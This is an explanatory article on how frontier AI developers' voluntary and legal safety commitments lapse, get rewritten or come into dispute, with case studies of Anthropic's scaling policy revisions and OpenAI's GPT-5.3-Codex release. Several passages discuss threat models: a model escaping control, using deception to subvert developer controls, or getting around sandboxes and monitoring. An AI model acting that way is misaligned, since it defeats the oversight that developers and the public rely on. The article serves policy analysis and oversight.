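# Continued deployment of AI systems under lapsed or disputed safety commitments

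## What AI safety commitments are and how they can lapse or come into dispute

An AI safety commitment is a developer's stated promise to test its models for dangers, put safeguards around them, disclose what it finds, or halt their development or deployment. The dangers are mostly large-scale, such as help with biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. Since 2023, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, have made such promises to the public, governments and customers, mostly voluntarily. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety policy during 2025, and noted that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn any of these practices into law.

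An AI safety commitment can expire, the developer can rewrite it, or the developer and its critics can discover that they never agreed on what it meant. By then the model it covers may have millions of users, and someone has to decide whether those users keep access.

Deployment means putting a model to use. In external deployment, people and organizations outside the company use the model. In internal deployment, the developer's own staff and systems use it, often well before any release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates both from research, in which the company trains and tests a model in a sealed-off environment, and describes a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The distinction between external and internal deployment matters legally because California's law on advanced AI defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A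 model that only the developer's staff use is therefore not deployed under that definition, although other parts of the law do apply to it.

### Four kinds of commitment

Safety commitments differ mainly in who can change them and who can enforce them. The loosest are joint pledges to governments. In July 2023 several companies agreed to eight voluntary commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). They promised to have their own staff and outside experts attack each major new model in search of flaws (red-teaming), and to publish a report on every significant new release. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than the best models then available, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intended the commitments to last only until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force.

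Sixteen companies went further in May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments. They committed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Each framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. In the extreme, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing could keep the risk below the threshold. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the text. Like the White House pledge, it includes no penalty for breaking the commitments.

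A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is one example. The company writes and interprets the document, and can amend it.

Contract terms bind a developer and a particular customer. For instance, a developer may sell a government access to a model on condition that nobody uses it for certain purposes. The best-known example is Anthropic's limits on what the Pentagon could do with its models, which the two sides disputed in 2026. Either party can go to court over the contract, but outsiders often cannot read it.

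Legal duties are the only safety commitments that a developer cannot decline. The main examples are California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. Both draw heavily on frameworks that companies had already developed, so this section explains how a framework works before turning to the law.

### How a safety framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. It also covers an AI agent for internal use only, if the agent is a substantial advance in capability, and an existing model if the conditions of its use change enough, for instance because OpenAI lets customers retrain it.

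OpenAI then runs automated evaluations on tasks such as troubleshooting the laboratory work behind a biological threat. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Each evaluation has a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. OpenAI treats even a careful result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since better tools may later draw more out of the same model.

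The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The group weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a score alone, and it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside evaluators.

The two thresholds are High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give someone with a basic technical background meaningfully more help than the tools of 2021 in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can carry out every step of making a biological threat without human intervention.

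If a model is rated High, OpenAI must protect the model's files against theft to a stated standard, and it must have safeguards against misuse in place before external deployment. If the rating is for cybersecurity, large-scale internal deployment also requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning harm that the model causes on its own. The company compiles a Safeguards Report on the ways harm could occur, the obstacles to each, and the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and may reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

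If a model is rated Critical, OpenAI is to "halt further development", whatever its release plans, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI itself writes the standard for resuming development. The clause had been hypothetical for over a year when, in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

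Under another clause, OpenAI may loosen its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

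Other companies' frameworks follow the same if-then pattern in different terms. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not yet supply, the company promised to act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level.

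AI companies' safety policies are broadly similar, but not all of them include a promise to stop. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for deployment, but only nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had both kinds of condition, and Cohere had neither.

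### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The law (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which are models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

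A large developer must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for managing these risks. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need permission to make the change, and the law doesn't set a minimum standard for the new version.

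By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can do this in a system card, the report that usually accompanies a model. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Critical incidents include a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the Office summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the public cannot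 see them.

The law also forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or their management of that risk, and forbids large developers from making such statements about compliance with their frameworks. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. A large developer can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, report an incident, tell the truth about compliance, or follow its own framework. The last of these makes a company's voluntary policy enforceable in court. It is in the statute, but the summary in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) leaves it out.

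SB 53 lets each developer decide which capabilities are too dangerous and when to halt, then holds the developer to those decisions. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, explains that the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and empowers government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

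The biggest companies, however, now keep two sets of documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers its legal obligations, while the *Preparedness Framework* still covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic likewise handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. A developer can argue that only the document it publishes for the law is its framework under the law, and that breaking a promise made only in the voluntary policy carries no penalty. The opposing argument is that a voluntary policy could also meet the statute's definition of a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk. The rule against false statements about managing that risk applies to statements in any document.

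SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, or where federal law preempts it.

In Europe, the AI Act sets the legal duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice offers one way to meet them. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign can show compliance with the Act by adhering to the Code, while those that don't sign have the same duties and must prove compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. In the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask developers of the most advanced models to adopt, keep current and follow a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing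 large-scale risks. The framework's risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached, which prevents developers from running out of thresholds.

### Lapse, dispute and two questions

A lapsed commitment no longer binds the developer. A commitment can expire, as the White House pledge would once equivalent regulations came into force. It can also lapse when the developer misses a deadline, as any Seoul signatory did if it had no framework by the French summit, or when a condition it depends on fails. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes promises that hold only while the company can be confident that rival developers are taking the same precautions. Finally, the developer can withdraw a commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did.

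A disputed commitment is still in force, but the parties or outside critics disagree about what it means or whether it applies to a given model. In a plain breach, everyone agrees on what the developer promised, and the developer fails to do it. The two are hard to separate in practice because a developer accused of a breach has a strong incentive to answer that the promise meant something else or did not cover that model, which turns the accusation into a dispute.

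The texts leave room for such answers. OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" a risk, and its framework covers deployments with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold. SB 53 also depends on what counts as a "material" change. Developers have a serious defense of loose wording, which is that the science is young and a precise test written today may measure the wrong thing in a year. Anthropic makes this case in its 2026 policy, saying it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It also concedes that one party's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's. Critics worry about who gets to choose between those ideas. When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group makes the final determination, which makes it hard to show that the company has broken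 its promise.

When a safety commitment has lapsed or is in dispute, two independent questions matter: whether the model concerned is still deployed, and whether outsiders can tell if the developer met the commitment. A developer may withdraw a model even though nobody outside the company can tell whether it met its commitment. It may also keep selling a model when anyone who compares the model's system card with the developer's framework can see that the developer fell short.

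| Question | Where to look | What can hide the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does deployment continue? | Customers' access to the model (external deployment); use by the developer's staff and systems (internal deployment) | A model withheld from the public may be in daily use inside the company |
| Can outsiders see whether the developer is keeping the commitment? | System cards, dated versions of the framework, outside evaluators' findings | Redactions, confidential reports to the state, wording that only the developer interprets |

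## How commitments stop binding: missed deadlines, end clauses and rewritten policies

A commitment lapses most simply when the developer misses a deadline. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, which committed it to publishing a safety framework by the French summit of February 2025. That month it published only a draft, which was to apply to models it had not yet begun to develop. xAI promised a revised version by May 10, 2025, but missed that deadline too. It released Grok 4 in July and published the finished framework in August.

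xAI has a defense for the first date, since the Seoul text asked companies to publish a framework and a draft is arguably a publication. It has none for the second, which it chose itself.

The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model relied on the thresholds in each company's framework. By missing the deadline for its framework, xAI also left this promise without effect, because it had no threshold for a model to exceed. The Seoul text did not require companies to have a framework before releasing models, and Grok stayed on sale throughout the delay. Since January 2026, a large developer without a framework has risked a fine under SB 53.

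### The end clause of the 2023 White House commitments

The White House commitments of July 2023 were to end once equivalent regulation came into force. That October, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025.

Rescinding the order did not end the commitments. The companies had made them before the order existed, and the end clause applies only once regulation arrives. If anything, the rescission prolonged the commitments. But the administration that had collected them, and might have asked whether the companies were keeping them, was no longer in office.

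At least one company continued to treat the commitments as in force after the rescission. In May 2025, four months later, Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy helped to satisfy both the White House and the Seoul commitments. Anthropic left out both references when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The omission doesn't withdraw either promise, but someone who reads only the current policy would not learn that they exist.

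It is unclear whether the end clause has taken effect since then. SB 53 and the EU's AI Act now overlap with the 2023 commitments in some areas, such as published risk assessments. The commitments also included ways of marking AI-generated images and sound, which SB 53 does not address. The clause doesn't specify whose regulations count, or whether the eight commitments end together or one by one. A company could argue that they ended when SB 53 took effect, and a critic could answer that one state's law on catastrophic risk is too narrow to be "substantially the same". No body has the authority to settle the dispute. The answer makes little difference for models already in use, since the commitments mostly concern testing and reporting on new ones.

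### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2025

A developer can also end a commitment by rewriting it. The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework that any AI company published.

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. It put the models of the time, such as Claude 2, at ASL-2. An ASL-3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. Each level required one set of safeguards for possessing a model and another for deploying it. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay deploying new ones, whenever it could build models faster than it could supply the safeguards. It expected the ASL-3 requirements to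 be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the company's own policy.

The second important promise covered safety levels that nobody had yet defined. Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, ASL-5 before training an ASL-4 model, and so on, so that rules would always be in place for the next model.

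Anthropic (2026) lists some small breaches from the policy's first year on its page of policy updates. It finished one round of evaluations three days past the three-month limit and changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy. Some tests did not use basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and tests in one domain were not designed to establish the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be minimal, and the models in use stayed on sale. Version 2.0, in October 2024, loosened two of the rules it had breached, extending the interval between evaluations to six months and replacing the fixed margin with informal estimates.

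In version 2.1 (March 31, 2025), Anthropic dropped its promise to define the next level in advance. It explained in the changelog that dangerous capabilities don't come grouped in discrete levels, and committed instead to reconsidering all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The updates page announced the new commitment without mentioning the promise it replaced.

Seven weeks later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), an article in the newsletter Obsolete, accused the company of releasing the model without having defined ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article was published, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capabilities that would call for ASL-4. Obsolete answered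 that the 2023 promise had also covered evaluations to warn that a model was getting close to ASL-4.

The texts support part of each side's account. In version 2.2, in force when Opus 4 came out, Anthropic described capabilities that would require ASL-4 protection, such as substantial help to the weapons program of a moderately resourced state. It planned to use a future update to add more information on what most of that protection would involve. But when it announced the original policy, Anthropic had said that it was committed to writing the ASL-4 measures before it reached ASL-3. The release of Opus 4 did not meet that commitment, but Anthropic had withdrawn it in March.

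The 2023 deadline was tied to training an ASL-3 model, not releasing it, so the promise may have come due before Anthropic withdrew it. But Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 safeguards. It said it could not rule out the need and was applying them as a precaution.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard already excluded theft by highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and version 2.2 excluded theft by any sophisticated insider. Anthropic argued that the danger from weapons advice came more from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters than from a few employees stealing its files.

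### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic replaced the whole policy on February 24, 2026. On the same day, in a separate dispute, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use (The Indian Express, *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, 2026). The table compares the new policy's main clauses with the earlier ones, and with the changes Anthropic made in four further versions up to July.

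| Subject | Before 2026 | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Versions 3.1 to 3.4 (April to July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep risk acceptable | Anthropic must delay only in two scenarios, both of which depend on its rivals | Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too |
| Safeguards for future levels | ASL-4 standards to follow in a later update | No further levels; developers should make a "strong argument" that risk is low | No change |
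| AI that automates AI research | A model able to do an entry-level researcher's job requires a case that Anthropic has reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels | One higher threshold: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. A "strong argument" is a recommendation to the industry | Anthropic redefines the threshold twice |
| New biological and chemical weapons | Substantial help to a state program is expected to require ASL-4 protection | Protection at least as strong as ASL-3, over more kinds of use | The model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist |
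| Theft of models by states | Protection required once AI dramatically accelerates AI progress | A recommendation to the industry | No change |
| Staff access to unredacted risk reports | No such reports | All regular-clearance staff | At least 200 employees |

The most important change, shown in the first row, is that Anthropic's duty to stop now depends mainly on what other companies are doing. Under the old policy, it depended on Anthropic's own models and safeguards. Nothing in the new policy would require Anthropic to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. Some press accounts oversimplify this. The Indian Express, for example, reported that Anthropic would not stop in that case, but the policy contains no such statement.

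On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old threshold for automated research, set at the level of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently. The same day, it still published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for its more capable models whether or not they crossed the threshold. The new policy removed that threshold and the duty to make a case for safety on reaching it.

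When Anthropic weakened its promise to stop, it took on new duties to explain its decisions. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that covers its public models and its riskier internal ones and gives its reasons for continuing. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If its case for continuing relies heavily on comparison with competitors, the report needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company accountable. Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments.

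Anthropic has met some of those targets. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. Anthropic itself set the target, which was to match or beat the combined findings of outside participants in its bug bounties, and judged whether the system met it.

The rewrite had no direct effect on the models in use. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, emphasizes that the company did not lower any existing safeguard. The company did weaken its promise to add stronger ones later.

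The later versions made smaller changes, but a small change to a definition can matter a lot. In version 3.0, the threshold for automated research could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the pace of progress. Anthropic later chose the pace of progress. In its example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

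In July, Anthropic added that a steady pace of progress would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. It reasoned that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and that the trend may just continue if other sources of progress are shrinking. AI could therefore become responsible for much of the progress that maintains the trend without meeting the threshold.

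### The case for version 3.0

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does, so if one company stops while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace and the one that stopped can no longer do safety research on the best models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as telling *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

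Anthropic (2026) added, when it announced the new version, that the old policy had stopped working as intended. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but these results were not enough to show that it was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. Meanwhile, politics in Washington had turned toward competitiveness and growth.

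According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that a company has an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so means very costly safeguards or a halt. The public may then get a misleading picture of the risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), a board member wrote that they preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

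The collective action problem is real, but Anthropic's evidence supports a smaller change than the one it made. To illustrate how hard the higher levels would be for one company, Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that SL5, its top grade of security for model files, was "currently not possible". But the requirement that Anthropic turned into an industry recommendation was roughly SL4, one grade lower. SL4 may also be too costly for a company acting alone, but the SL5 finding does not show this. Anthropic also acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others race ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

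The argument about incentives is stronger. The old policy already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund point out that relying on this exception would have tempted the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small, even when it wasn't. They first reacted badly to the new policy, then came to prefer it to a pause commitment they had never expected Anthropic to honor. They still faulted the company for not making inexpensive, unconditional promises in its place, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, and for not campaigning harder for the regulation that its own argument implies is needed.

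### Whether amending the policy broke a promise

Critics accept much of this but still say Anthropic broke its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credited the company with announcing the change openly and in advance. But he argued that people had relied on the old promises, and that going back on them made it harder for governments and other labs to trust the company. In a second post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

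Anthropic's best defense is that every version of the policy allowed for changes. When Obsolete asked in 2025 what a commitment meant if the company could reverse it, the spokesperson said Anthropic could not do so at will. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy must propose a change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Trust. On this view, because the policy included a procedure for revising it, Anthropic promised only to follow the version in force, and anyone who relied on more than that misread the promise. The timing also favors Anthropic, which withdrew the pledge before it had to choose, for any model, between stopping and breaking its word.

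The critics can point to the first version of the policy, from 2023, in which Anthropic described updates as defining higher levels and making "course corrections to existing levels and safety measures" as it learned more. A reader could reasonably conclude that Anthropic might change the requirements of each level but would keep its promise to pause if it could not meet them. In a footnote, Anthropic also ruled out using other companies' models to justify a lower safety level, in order to avoid a "race to the bottom". The footnote was about how to classify a model, which is a narrower matter than whether to pause, but in it Anthropic rejected the same kind of reasoning about rivals that it relied on in 2026.

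Later versions of the policy, from October 2024, contained the broader exception for careless rivals, so anyone who read them closely knew that the pledge was conditional. But the exception was in a footnote, while Anthropic had advertised the pause. Williams and Freund found that many people took the pledge as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

An amendment made by the proper procedure can't breach the document it amends, so Anthropic is right on the narrow question of breach. But the amendment can still break a promise the company encouraged people to rely on, and the critics have the better case on that point. Anthropic itself says the policy pushed its staff to build the ASL-3 safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks. The policy could hardly have had these effects if people had thought Anthropic would drop the difficult parts as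 they came due.

### Conditions about rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both now have commitments that depend on what their competitors do, but the two work in opposite directions. OpenAI keeps its full safeguards by default and may loosen them only after confirming that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

Anthropic once had a similar exception, which Williams and Freund show grew over time. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor's recklessness was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy also allowed this if any developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic promised to press the US government to regulate the risk if it used the exception.

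Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Its appendix on competitors requires a delay in two scenarios, both involving "highly capable" models, which are those that reach the threshold for automated AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
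- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind. It must then match their overall reduction in risk, and delay until it can.

The most likely situation lies between the two, with several companies close together and at least one having weak or unknown safeguards. The appendix requires no delay in that case. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, which leaves it free to continue. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026) describes another Anthropic offer, to slow down if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

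A defender would reply that conditional promises can still help careful companies coordinate, because each can promise more if it knows it won't have to keep the promise alone. Anthropic hopes the appendix will reward competitors who show their safeguards openly. A third clause requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to match any clearly better safeguard it could adopt at similar cost, although it need not delay a model to do so.

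The appendix became more than hypothetical in November 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of double (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed the threshold.

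On November 10, days after METR's review, Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated in the system card that the model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because the system card concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's whole research effort.

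Anthropic's May 2025 policy would have required at least security against theft by states for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress, and the company also expected to have to make a case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned goals to acceptable levels. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits the company to projects such as ambitious security research, logging all critical development work and having AI check the logs for suspicious behavior, but does not by itself require a halt. Anthropic declared the threshold met based on a forecast, well before it had proof, which lends some support to Karnofsky's argument. The critics also have some support, because the declaration obliged the company to do much less than it once would have.

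Anthropic then chose to slow down. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay that included a section on the company's "voluntary actions". Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Tech Trenches objected that outsiders could check neither the original date nor the new one, and that Anthropic alone would decide when it was ready to resume. The delay applied to future models, so Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company had released three weeks earlier, stayed in use.

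## Releases made while the wording of a commitment was disputed

Sometimes a developer leaves a commitment's text unchanged but argues that it never meant what critics take it to mean. Critics then have no old and new versions to compare, as they would if the developer had rewritten it. By the time the developer makes this argument, the model is usually on the market, and it stays there during the dispute.

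### GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026)

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs software with little supervision, on February 5, 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated it as High in cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework, the first time it had given a model that rating. OpenAI applied the rating as a precaution. It was not certain that the model had reached the threshold, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the preset scores on all three of the company's hacking evaluations.

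OpenAI put safeguards against misuse in place, but the dispute was about safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required people who often used the riskier hacking abilities to verify their identity through a "trusted access" program. Fortune (2026) noted that such a program is one of the safeguards the framework suggests.

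The framework sets out its rules in a table, with separate columns for the threshold, the risk and the safeguards. The dispute depends on this layout. In shortened form, these are the entries for a model rated High in cybersecurity:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets |
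| Associated risk | More attacks, on a larger scale. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model that could get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its ability to manage every other risk |
| Safeguards | Security controls; safeguards against misuse "for external deployment"; safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment"; help for cyberdefense |

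The misalignment safeguards concern OpenAI's own use of the model, so delaying the public release would not have satisfied the requirement. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its Codex team had already used early versions to debug the model's training and manage its deployment.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, read the safeguards column literally. The column requires misalignment safeguards for a model rated High, and OpenAI had given the model that rating but did not appear to have the safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the group alleged OpenAI had therefore broken SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

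OpenAI's system card supports the factual part of this allegation. The company had been monitoring its internally deployed models for five months, but only after the fact, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action in progress. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal deployment. Whether the framework required such safeguards for this model remained in question.

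OpenAI said it did not. The company wrote in the same system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines such autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a cyberattack. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated this autonomy on proxy tests, that internal experts including the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

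### Which reading fits the text

The case for OpenAI's reading starts from the purpose of the safeguards, which is to stop a model from escaping control or sabotaging research inside the company. A model that can hack but cannot work alone for long is poorly placed to do either, and the framework's risk column describes a model with both abilities. A second table, on capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, also lists a misalignment report as a potential response when a model with long-range autonomy is rated High in any category.

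Critics can answer that the autonomy condition is outside the safeguards column. That column has its own conditions, such as "for external deployment", and OpenAI could have added autonomy to them. The second table also poses a problem for OpenAI. If long-range autonomy could already prompt a misalignment report for any High model, it is unclear why OpenAI wrote a separate requirement for cybersecurity, unless that requirement was meant to apply without autonomy.

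Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him, and Mowshowitz agreed. But Zach Stein-Perlman, one of OpenAI's harsher critics, had already noticed the ambiguity. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), he wrote that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, and added in a footnote that they might apply only to models with long-range autonomy. The "probably" was in his post by September 2025, months before the release. This makes it less likely that OpenAI invented the ambiguity to excuse a breach. It also supports the Midas Project's further complaint that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model, since an outsider had published the problem well before the company "recently realized" it was there.

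A third reading, based on an appendix to the framework, is that the requirement applied but OpenAI could have met it without building new safeguards. The appendix lists several claims that can establish that a model is safe from misalignment, including that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI suggests supporting this claim with evaluations showing that the model cannot act alone in the way the company fears.

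This reading and OpenAI's have almost the same result for a model that clearly lacks autonomy. They differ when nobody knows how autonomous the model is, because the appendix requires OpenAI to show that autonomy is absent, while OpenAI's reading lets it proceed as long as it has no evidence that autonomy is present.

### Whether the model was autonomous

OpenAI did not have the evaluations that the appendix describes. It acknowledged in the system card that it lacked robust tests and thresholds for long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on the command line. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 64% for its predecessor and 65.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI did not say what score would have counted as autonomy.

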